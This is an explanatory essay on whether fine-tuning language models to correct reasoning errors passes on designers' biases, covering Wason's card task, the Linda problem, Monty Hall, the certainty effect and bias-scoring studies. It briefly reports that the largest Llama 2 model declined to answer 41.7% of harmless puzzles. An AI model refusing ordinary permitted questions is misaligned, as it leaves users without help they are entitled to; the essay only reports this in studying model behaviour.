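# Does fine-tuning language models to fix reasoning errors pass on their designers' biases?

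## The question and the training methods behind it

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. They make reasoning errors, which developers try to remove by fine-tuning, that is, by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Designers choose the training data, the scoring and the standard for correct answers, while annotators write answers for the model to learn from or judge the answers it produces. In June 2024 Mirco Musolesi, a computer scientist at University College London, asked whether people who teach models to reason better also impose their own flaws on them. He also asked whether people want machines that make mistakes as humans do or perfect ones.

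The question arose from a study of how language models fail at puzzles that people also fail. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve tasks from psychology and sorted the answers by whether they were correct and whether they were human-like. They had reviewed the research on irrationality in AI the year before.

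### The 2024 study

Psychologists devised the tasks to expose cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a stated standard of correct reasoning. Many go back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed from the 1970s on that people misjudge probabilities in predictable ways. In their "Linda problem", people read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most then rate it more likely that she is a bank clerk and a feminist than that she is a bank clerk, although she cannot be both without being a bank clerk. The standard in the 2024 study was logic and probability theory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each model each task ten times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and so collected 120 answers per model.

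One of the twelve tasks is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K does not matter, because the rule covers only vowels. People go wrong on the 4, which does not matter either, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants behind it.

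Of Wason's first 128 students, five gave the right answer, 46% picked the vowel and the even number, and 33% picked the vowel alone, according to Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*. One explanation is that people look for cards that could confirm a rule and overlook those that could refute it. The mistake is also hard to correct. Participants who turned over the 7 at Wason's request and found a vowel on the back still insisted that there had been no need to choose that card. Even when he explained the error in advance, with examples, very few answers were fully correct, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

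The card puzzle also illustrates the four categories used to sort answers. A model that answers "E and 7" with a sound argument is correct and human-like. If its argument is muddled, the answer is correct but not human-like. "E and 4" is a mistake people make, so it counts as a human-like error. Any other wrong answer, such as "K and 7", is another kind of error, as is a sound argument followed by the wrong final answer. The table gives each category as a percentage of a model's 120 answers.

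| Model (developer) | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 69.2 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 55.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 0.8 |
| Bard (Google) | 35.8 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 29.2 | 4.2 | 21.7 | 44.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 70b (Meta) | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
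| Llama 2 13b (Meta) | 5.0 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 7b (Meta) | 2.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. Human-like errors were a minority of the errors in every model. GPT-3.5 made the most, at 21.7%, but it made about twice as many errors of other kinds. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concluded that the models were irrational, but not in the way people are. The models got sums wrong, contradicted themselves, and gave different answers to the same question from one run to the next.

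The results varied considerably between tasks, which the totals don't show. Bard got Wason's card task wrong all ten times, making a human-like error each time, and it made no other human-like errors in the study. GPT-4 made only five, one on the card task and four on a second version of the same puzzle. The claim that models do not fail as people do was therefore true on average over the twelve tasks, but false for the card task.

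The second version is about postage. A letter to the USA needs a stamp of at least 90 cents, and four letters show a 90-cent stamp, the word Italy, a 50-cent stamp and the word USA. The logic is the same as with the cards. People find this version much easier, but the models did no better on it. GPT-4 fell from nine correct answers out of ten to six, and Claude 2 from six to four. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suspected that the models' training data included the famous versions of the puzzles. In one answer, Bard stated that the 50-cent letter and the USA letter both needed turning, but then named only the USA letter.

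None of this settles Musolesi's question, because all seven were finished chat models, and comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training introduced an error.

### What later tests found

The figures in the table are out of date. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collected the chatbots' answers in August and September 2023, and developers have since replaced all seven models. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic tests on commercial models from the first half of 2026 and no longer found the old bias-related errors.

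They persisted on less familiar problems. The same models averaged 96% on textbook probability exercises and 59% on problems chosen because intuition misleads people on them. When Avena and colleagues disguised famous puzzles while keeping their structure, performance fell by more than 20% on average. One of their puzzles alters the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the altered version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host then reveals the other sheep. Staying is now better, because a contestant at the wanted sheep's door was certain to see the other sheep, whereas a contestant at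 the car's door would have seen it only half the time. Several models still answered "switch", which looks more like recalling the answer to the original problem than making the usual human mistake of thinking that switching makes no difference.

Results on Wason's puzzle depend heavily on what the rule is about. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, rewrote the puzzle as a check on airline passengers, who must show a passport if they are leaving the country. In English, 11 of 58 people solved it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in all 58 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 54 and GPT-4o in 49. In Russian, GPT-4o was right in 24 of 53 runs, slightly fewer than the number of people who solved it in that language.

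Rules that state a duty, like the airline rule, turn out to be easier. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 new versions of the puzzle, half with rules about duties (a nurse must wear gloves if there is blood) and half with arbitrary rules like the one about vowels. It tests them on models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three of the four models with special training in reasoning scored between 97.5% and 100% on duties, and the fourth scored 67.5%. On arbitrary rules, the four scored between 40% and 70%. People also do better on duties. Many of the models' mistakes fitted matching bias, a known human pattern in which a person picks the cards that the rule mentions and overlooks the word "not". But on arbitrary rules, some of the reasoning models' wrong choices were the opposite of what matching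 bias predicts.

A resemblance between models and people needs careful interpretation. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 downloadable models with published human data on 13 psychological tasks and found that a model can show the same overall effect as people while making different errors.

Some recent models rarely make human errors, even when asked to play people who would. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) had four models play people with various personalities and habits of thought, and gave them trick questions. One question asks how many cubic feet of dirt there are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The answer is zero, because a hole contains no dirt, but it is tempting to say 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every question right in every role, even when playing people who seldom stop to think. The other three models got some questions wrong, but roughly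 half to four fifths of their characters had perfect scores, compared with fewer than one in ten of 473 real adults. Since these models were playing roles, their mistakes are weak evidence of how they answer questions otherwise.

### How a model is made, with one puzzle as the example

Between 2023 and 2026, then, the human errors on famous puzzles largely disappeared from models' answers. Following Wason's cards through each stage of training helps show where people's flaws could enter. The answers below are invented for illustration.

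In **pretraining**, the first stage, developers start with a network whose parameters are random numbers and train it on huge collections of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. The result is a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model given the card puzzle will produce a likely continuation, which might be "E and 7", since textbooks discuss the puzzle, "E and 4", since people write that too, or another puzzle. Nobody at this stage has marked one continuation as correct, so the model learns from whatever people tend to write about such problems, right or wrong.

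**Supervised fine-tuning** is usually the first step of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Someone supplies questions with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says this step teaches a model to respond to instructions. For the card puzzle, an annotator might write out why E and 7 need turning and why the 4 does not. The model then becomes more likely to give that answer and to argue in that style on similar problems. If the annotator believed the answer was "E and 4", the model would learn that just as effectively, because training compares its output only with the supplied text. The people who choose the examples also decide what kinds of problem the model practises on and what a good explanation looks like.

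**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains the model on people's judgements instead of written answers. The model produces several answers to the card puzzle, and annotators say which they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices, without a reward model. Both methods rely on what people prefer, and an annotator who wrongly believes the answer is "E and 4" will prefer a confident statement of it to the correct "E and 7". Wason's participants show how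 firmly a person can hold that belief. Some developers use another language model as the judge, which is cheaper but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, may pass on the judge's own biases.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** keeps the machinery of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking program, which removes the annotator's preference. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models. For the card puzzle, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored key, "E and 7", and rewards a match. The method works best for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. For open-ended tasks, developers may write a list of criteria and have a language model grade each one, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the outcome then depends strongly on how good that grader is. RLVR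 can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, which is the central point of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training. A model that never answers "E and 7" gets no reward to learn from. A program that looks only at the final answer also rewards "E and 7" whether or not the argument for it was sound. In the 2024 study, nearly a quarter of Bard's answers were correct but had faulty reasoning, and such a program would have rewarded them all.

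According to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning often goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to RLVR, skipping training on human preferences. This removes one way for human error to enter, but people still wrote the pretraining text, the worked answers and the answer key.

### What "imposing our flaws" can mean

Musolesi's phrase covers three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

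The most literal version of the question is whether models pick up people's mistakes, either from text or from judgements. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces cognitive biases in models partly to errors in human writing and partly to RLHF, where the raters are themselves biased. It also traces them to the way the networks process text in sequence, which makes them sensitive to the order of information, whatever the data. So a human-looking error in a finished model may have come from pretraining, an annotator or the architecture. Only the annotator's contribution counts as something that corrective training imposed. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, preferably with different annotators or different data.

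**Designers can also impose a contestable view of good reasoning.** This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because any correction needs a normative standard, a rule for deciding which answer is right. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that choosing one is never neutral. Their example is a treatment with a 10% death rate beside another with a 90% survival rate. Most people prefer the second, which is a bias by the standard of logic because the two are mathematically the same. But a doctor may choose the hopeful wording on purpose, with the alternatives in mind, to help a patient decide, and a reader who attaches no meaning to the wording then misses what the doctor meant to convey. Sacco (2025), in *Biases, evolutionary mismatch and the comparative analysis of human versus artificial cognition*,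 a published comment on the 2024 study, makes the related objection that habits of thought that look irrational against an abstract benchmark may have served people well in the surroundings where they developed.

The objection is strong for the two treatments, weak for a sum, and somewhere in between for Wason's cards. The answer "E and 7" follows if you read the rule as a logician does, but psychologists have disputed whether people should read it that way. Comparing a model before and after training won't settle such a case, because both sides can agree on what the model does and still disagree about whether it is an error.

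**New errors.** Training may also produce faults that neither people nor the base model had. These faults come from the design of the training, not from anyone's reasoning. Dentella and colleagues mention biases that researchers have found only in language models, including a tendency to answer "yes". The largest Llama 2 model declined to answer 41.7% of the harmless puzzles in the 2024 study, which no human bias explains. People do not make the many "other errors" that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found, but nobody tested whether the base models made them too. Some may therefore be products of fine-tuning, and others gaps in skill that fine-tuning had not yet closed.

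## What counts as a reasoning error

Fine-tuning moves a model towards whatever its designers mark as correct, so they need a normative standard before they can correct anything. In supervised fine-tuning, they use this standard to choose which worked answers go into the training data. In RLHF, annotators apply whatever standard they have in mind when they prefer one answer to another, and in RLVR the standard is the answer key.

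Pretraining does not supply a standard for what counts as a reasoning error. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that developers train language models to predict the next piece of text but judge them on whether their answers are correct and coherent. The standard has to come from outside pretraining, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed several.

### The standard picture and its rivals

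Most tests of cognitive bias, including the 2024 study, judge people or models by the rules of logic, probability theory and decision theory. In *Without Good Reason* (1996), the philosopher Edward Stein called this the standard picture of rationality. Samuels, Stich and Faucher note in *Reason and Rationality* (1999) that it is attractive because it gives fairly precise verdicts and applies to every possible reasoner.

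Its weak point is the step from a formal rule to advice about what to think. Suppose you believe that all birds can fly, and you learn that penguins are birds. It follows that penguins can fly, but the sensible response is to give up the belief about birds. You can use logic to find that your beliefs conflict, but not to decide which one to drop. Samuels and colleagues consider a more cautious translation of the rule into advice, which is only that you must not accept the premises while denying the conclusion. They add that indefinitely many such translations are possible and that a principled way of choosing among them will be hard to find. Designers face a practical version of this problem, because a model trained only to judge whether conclusions follow may be bad at judging whether they are true, and vice versa.

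Some philosophers judge reasoning by its results instead of by rules. Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, distinguish those who want reasoning to produce mostly true beliefs from those who want it to produce mostly useful ones. On either view, there seems to be little reason to follow a rule of logic or probability where another method works better. Defenders of the rules can reply that decision theory is the best long-run method of getting what you want, but that is plausible only if calculation takes no time or effort.

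**Bounded rationality** starts from the fact that reasoning takes time and effort. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option, so they take the first one that is good enough. **Resource rationality**, also called computational rationality, is a more demanding standard. A decision meets it only if it has the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and effort needed to reach it.

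The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of **ecological rationality**, which judges a rule of thumb by how well it suits the environment in which people use it. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities can guess that it is the larger one. This rule ignores almost all other information about the cities, but it works wherever people talk more about large cities than small ones.

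An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman illustrates how these standards differ. They gave one group five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and another group five seconds to estimate the same product with the numbers in ascending order. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, respectively, and the right answer is 40,320. By the standard picture, both groups were wrong, and they gave different estimates of the same product. By Simon's standard, they did little wrong, since nobody can finish the multiplication in five seconds and it is reasonable to extrapolate from the first few steps.

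Even so, Simon's side agrees that 512 is the wrong product. Bounded rationality excuses the person's error without making the answer correct. The excuse also depends on the reasoner's limits, and a model's limits differ from a person's. A model that must answer without writing out any steps may have a reason to extrapolate, but a model with a calculator has none.

### Linda and the meaning of "probable"

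The Linda problem tests the rule that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If 10 of 100 women like Linda are bank clerks, at most 10 are feminist bank clerks. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), 142 students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank clerk or a feminist bank clerk, and 85% chose the feminist bank clerk. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank clerk more than she resembles a bank clerk. They also note that the rule holds in several non-standard theories of probability, so adopting one of those theories would not make the students' answer correct.

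Making the logic obvious helped less than Tversky and Kahneman expected. When they changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also showed 58 students an argument for each answer and asked which was more convincing, and 65% chose the bad argument, which relied on resemblance. Choosing the more convincing argument is close to what annotators do in RLHF. Training in statistics reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, as 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

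Gigerenzer replies that many of these people broke no rule, because they did not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. In ordinary speech it can mean plausible or credible. Listeners also expect what they are told to be relevant, and the description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is only whether a part can exceed the whole. A cooperative listener therefore looks for a meaning that makes the description useful. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, asked 18 students in Munich to solve the problem and then explain "probability" to someone who did not know the word. Fifteen gave the usual wrong answer. Only seven of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical.

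In another experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked people how typical Linda was of bank clerks, feminists and feminist bank clerks. This question gave the description of Linda a purpose, so people no longer had to read the next question as being about resemblance. The share of people who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%.

Asking for numbers had a larger effect. When 20 students were asked how many of 200 women like Linda are bank clerks and how many are feminist bank clerks, none broke the rule. Across the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the median rate of violations was 87% when people ranked probabilities and 17% when they estimated frequencies. They attributed about 30 of those 70 percentage points to people doing better when they estimate than when they rank, rather than to the word "probable".

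*The conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Bonini and Osherson, 2004) agrees with this reply that whether people make an error here depends on how they understand "probability" and "and". But three kinds of evidence suggest that misunderstanding explains only part of the results.

One way to avoid the word "probable" is to offer a bet. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose "bank teller and feminist", which cannot be a better bet than "bank teller" alone. That is well below the 85% who made the error when asked which was more probable, which gives Gigerenzer some support. But *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) found the error just as common with bets as with probabilities. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson worded their bets to discourage the likely misreadings and still saw frequent errors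 (*A different conjunction fallacy*, 2004).

People might also take "bank clerk" to mean "bank clerk and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested for this kind of misreading with doctors, who ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had assumed that a patient with a single listed symptom could also have others, and on that reading their ranking is a mistake.

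The third piece of evidence comes from an experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman, who were on opposite sides, designed together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and each participant saw only one of the descriptions being compared. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed "and are" as a clearer wording, but Kahneman predicted that the conjunction effect would persist with that wording. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

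| Experiment | Unrelated items alongside | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Same, with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Phrasing the question in frequencies did not remove the effect. Hertwig's clearer wording removed it only in the second experiment, and the much larger replication, which also left out the unrelated items, did not confirm that result. The effect is not universal, since Chandrashekar and colleagues found none for a second character, James, a bohemian who might be a Republican and an artist.

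Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, conclude that researchers have controlled for each suggested misreading without making the effect disappear. Samuels and colleagues point out a logical problem for the critics, which is that people cannot do better when problems are stated in frequencies unless something was wrong with their earlier answers.

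In the joint experiment, no participants contradicted themselves, because nobody estimated both numbers. The rule failed only when Mellers and colleagues compared groups. When the same people estimate both numbers, most of them follow the rule. If a language model gives 40 in one conversation and 25 in another, however, both answers come from the same model, not from different people.

The disagreement over how rational people are may be smaller than it looks. *Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop, 2002) argues that the two sides' central claims are compatible: people often go wrong by using rules of thumb, and they often do well when a problem comes in a form that suits them. Nobody in this debate denies that a part cannot exceed the whole, and this narrower point is the useful one for designing an answer key. Asking how many of 100 women fit each description tests that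 rule, but asking which description is more "probable" also tests how the model interprets the word. A key that allows only the mathematical reading could teach the model to misread people who mean "plausible".

### Monty Hall and the unstated assumption

In the usual answer key for the Monty Hall problem, switching doors wins two times out of three. This is correct only if the host knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it.

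If you pick door 1 in 300 games, the car will be behind it in about 100 of them and behind one of the other two doors in about 200. A host who knows where the car is can show you a goat every time. You therefore win about 100 games if you always stay and about 200, or 2/3 of them, if you always switch.

Now suppose the host opens one of the other two doors at random. In the 100 games where you have the car, he always reveals a goat. In the other 200, he reveals the car half the time, or in 100 games. That leaves 200 games in which you see a goat, and you have the car in 100 of them. Switching wins half of these games, so it makes no difference.

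You see the same thing in both cases, an open door and a goat. The answers differ because seeing a goat is evidence that you picked the car if the host might have revealed the car, but not if the host always shows a goat. If the host offered the switch only to contestants who had picked the car, switching would always lose.

In the Monty Hall problem, "switching makes no difference" is wrong if the host knowingly opens a losing door, but right if he picks one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal no prize. If a training question doesn't say how the host chooses, and the answer key gives 2/3 as the chance of winning by switching, the model learns a convention about the puzzle along with the probability theory. The convention is harmless as long as everyone shares it, but it can cause errors when a user describes a different host.

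But some answers are wrong even when the question leaves out an assumption. In the 1970s, researchers told staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease if nothing was known about the person's symptoms. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is about one in 51, or 2%. Only 18% gave an answer close to that, and 45% said 95%.

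The question omits how often the test detects the disease, but this cannot justify an answer of 95%, because a test that missed some cases would make the answer lower than 2%. Reaching 95% requires reading "false positive rate" as the share of positive results that are wrong, but the term means the share of healthy people who test positive. The correct calculation applies Bayes' rule for updating a probability on evidence. Some researchers now use this rule as a training target for language models.

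### The certainty effect and consistent choices

Decisions need a different standard because people want different things. The usual standard is expected utility. You give each outcome a number for how much it is worth to you, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.

It can be rational to choose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, even though the gamble pays 3,200 on average. Expected utility theory allows extra money to matter less the more you have. If the utility of a sum is its square root, the sure 3,000 has a utility of 54.8 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2, or 50.6, so a person this cautious should take the 3,000.

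Now divide both chances by four, which gives a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. In experiments that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, most people took the sure money in the first choice and went for the 4,000 in the second. The square-root rule does not allow this, because the 3,000 still comes out ahead, by 13.7 to 12.6. No other utility function allows it either. Setting the utility of nothing at zero, the first choice means that

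u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000),

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000).

Anyone who strictly prefers the sure 3,000 should therefore also prefer the 25% chance of it. Reversing the preference violates the theory, and psychologists attribute the reversal to the special appeal of certainty.

The reversal may or may not be irrational. The argument that it is irrational is easiest to see if the second choice is split into two stages. You have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where you can have either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, but you must choose between them before the first stage. The overall chances are still 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000. Someone who chooses the 4,000 in advance, but would take the sure 3,000 on reaching the second stage, has made a plan they would want to abandon.

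The defence is that people care about more than money. Losing a gamble hurts more when you could have had 3,000 for certain than when the alternative was another long shot. If that disappointment counts as part of the outcome, the second choice is no longer the first with smaller chances, and the contradiction disappears. But the theory then rules out very little, since almost any pair of choices becomes consistent once you add the right feelings. It is also unclear whether a language model choosing on a user's behalf should allow for disappointment unless the user would feel it.

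A designer who marked the sure 3,000 as biased would penalise caution that the theory permits. A fair test has to assess both choices together, which matters when interpreting reports of a certainty effect in language models.

### Whether removing a bias makes a model neutral

These examples can test a general argument against correcting cognitive biases. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Dentella and colleagues argued that such corrections rest on two doubtful assumptions: that cognitive biases do people no good, and that a model without them would be neutral.

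They argue against the first by pointing to cases such as the doctor's hopeful wording, where a habit that breaks the rules of logic helps people decide. They argue against the second with the example of a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians. If it turns, it will hit one person instead. A car biased towards inaction will carry on. Removing the bias makes it turn, but turning is no more neutral than carrying on.

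Most people agree that social stereotypes should be removed from language models, but Dentella and colleagues note that there is no such agreement about cognitive biases. They see two ways to proceed. Designers could try to remove all cognitive biases and accept purely logical thinking as the ideal, or they could keep the biases that work well in practice. The second option requires someone to decide what working well means, and the answer will vary with the situation and the people concerned. Dentella and colleagues also worry that users, who tend to trust machines that sound confident, may take a "debiased" model to be impartial.

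**The argument is strong for moral choices.** It doesn't follow from logic or probability theory that a car should hit one person to spare three. A designer who trains a model to give that answer has adopted the moral view that only the number of deaths matters. Many people share that view, but others think there is an important difference between killing and letting die.

It is also strong for framing, for a reason that Dentella and colleagues do not spell out. Suppose a model recommends the safe option when a question counts the lives saved, and the gamble when the same question counts the lives lost. Samuels, Stich and Faucher think it implausible that the standard picture can be applied to framing experiments in many different ways, and they are right that it rules out this pair of answers as inconsistent. But it does not determine which answer to change. Designers can make the model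 consistent by training it either always to play safe or always to gamble, and that choice depends on somebody's attitude to risk.

The argument is weak for arithmetic. A designer who marks 7 × 8 = 54 as wrong has literally made a normative choice by choosing a standard, but that choice favours nobody's outlook, because the answer is wrong by every standard on offer. Dentella and colleagues themselves accept that biases often lead to errors.

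Contradictions are nearly as clear. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's 2024 study, the smallest Llama 2 model produced an answer to the Monty Hall problem in which a contestant who stayed would lose and one who switched would win, but the conclusion was that switching made no difference. No cultural background or practical purpose makes sense of that. Browning and Theunissen's *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares strange behaviour in language models with the strange behaviour that social scientists meet in other cultures. In both cases, an observer has to ask when it is fair to call the behaviour irrational and explain it by something other than reasons. The Llama answer looks like a good candidate for that kind of explanation.

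Dentella and colleagues are therefore right that a model without cognitive biases need not be neutral. This is a reason to state which standard a correction uses, but it isn't an argument against correction in general. Their point matters more for some types of error than for others.

### From undisputed errors to contested ones

One way to rank reasoning errors is by how much a designer has to assume before marking an answer wrong. The order below runs roughly from undisputed to contested.

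1. **Slips in arithmetic and in reading the question.** These include a wrong product, or a miscopied number. Time pressure may excuse them in a person, but nobody defends the answer.
2. **Contradictions within one answer.** A model may give a sound argument and then a final answer that conflicts with it, as Bard did with the letters and stamps. The designer can mark this wrong without knowing the right answer.
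3. **Breaches of a formal rule when the question states everything that matters.** Examples are giving a higher number for feminist bank clerks than for bank clerks out of the same 100 women, or staying with the first door when the host is known always to reveal a goat. The designer has to assume only that the rule applies.
4. **The same mistakes when the wording is loose.** Here the question says "probable" without explanation, or does not say how the host chooses a door. The designer has to assume a reading, and someone with another reading may have reasoned well. Wason's original cards belong here if you accept that the rule has more than one reasonable interpretation.
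5. **Choices that do not fit together.** Framing effects and the reversal in the certainty effect break the standard theory of decision. The designer has to assume that the theory binds people who care about more than the stated outcomes, and then has to decide which of the two choices to change.
6. **Single choices that express an attitude to risk or a moral view.** Taking the sure 3,000 and refusing to turn the car are examples. Neither logic nor expected utility theory marks them as errors, so a designer who trains a model out of them is replacing one set of values with another.

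## Which biases come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning

Given a standard of correct reasoning, researchers can test the same model before and after fine-tuning. If a bias shows up only afterwards, fine-tuning may have taught it, for example through worked answers written by people who shared the bias. Or the base model may already have had the tendency, and fine-tuning brought it out by teaching the model to answer questions properly.

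### How to score a bias

A single answer rarely reveals a bias. A manager who spends 60% of a budget on advertising, for example, may have good reasons, or may be showing anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Researchers therefore ask each question in two versions, a neutral control and a treatment that adds whatever they expect to cause the bias, and measure how much the answer changes.

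Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote such pairs for 30 biases. In their anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must decide how much of a resource to put towards some purpose, in steps of 10% from nothing to all of it. The treatment adds a question beforehand, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" In its simplest form, the score is

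(treatment answer − control answer) / (larger of the two answers).

A model that chose 40% in the control and 60% in the treatment would score (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do, and a negative score means it moved in the opposite direction. When the model has to pick between named options, the score is usually the difference between two percentages. If it picks the option the bias favours in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions, it scores 0.20.

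A model that ignores the question will score zero for bias, just as an unbiased model will. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models alongside a program that chose at random, and the program averaged about zero. The smallest model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, also had a surprisingly low average, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests. A low score is evidence of little bias only if the model can do the task, and base models often can't.

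### Stronger biases after fine-tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three biases, comparing three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses.

The **decoy effect** is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone at $400 with a rating of 50 makes people more likely to pick the $350 phone. The third phone should not affect the choice between the other two, because it costs more than the $350 phone and has a lower rating. A different decoy can favour the cheaper phone.

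The **certainty effect** is the disputed reversal in which people prefer a sure 3,000 to a gamble on 4,000, but prefer the gamble on 4,000 once the 3,000 is also uncertain. Itzhak and colleagues used similar amounts and compared choices with and without a sure option, so they did not count caution itself as a bias.

**Belief bias** is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, but this doesn't prove that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds. People tend to accept the argument anyway because they know the conclusion is true. For comparison, Itzhak and colleagues used arguments with the same structure about invented things called "zint" and "thade". Their score is the gain in correct answers when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid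 argument has an unbelievable one. The same habit causes mistakes in the opposite cases, such as the diamond argument.

The table shows the scores. DaVinci is the base model of GPT-3. OpenAI's DaVinci-002 had instruction tuning, and DaVinci-003 had RLHF as well.

| Bias | DaVinci (base) | DaVinci-002 | DaVinci-003 | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 | Mistral (base) | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
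| Decoy, favouring the dearer option | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, favouring the cheaper option | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

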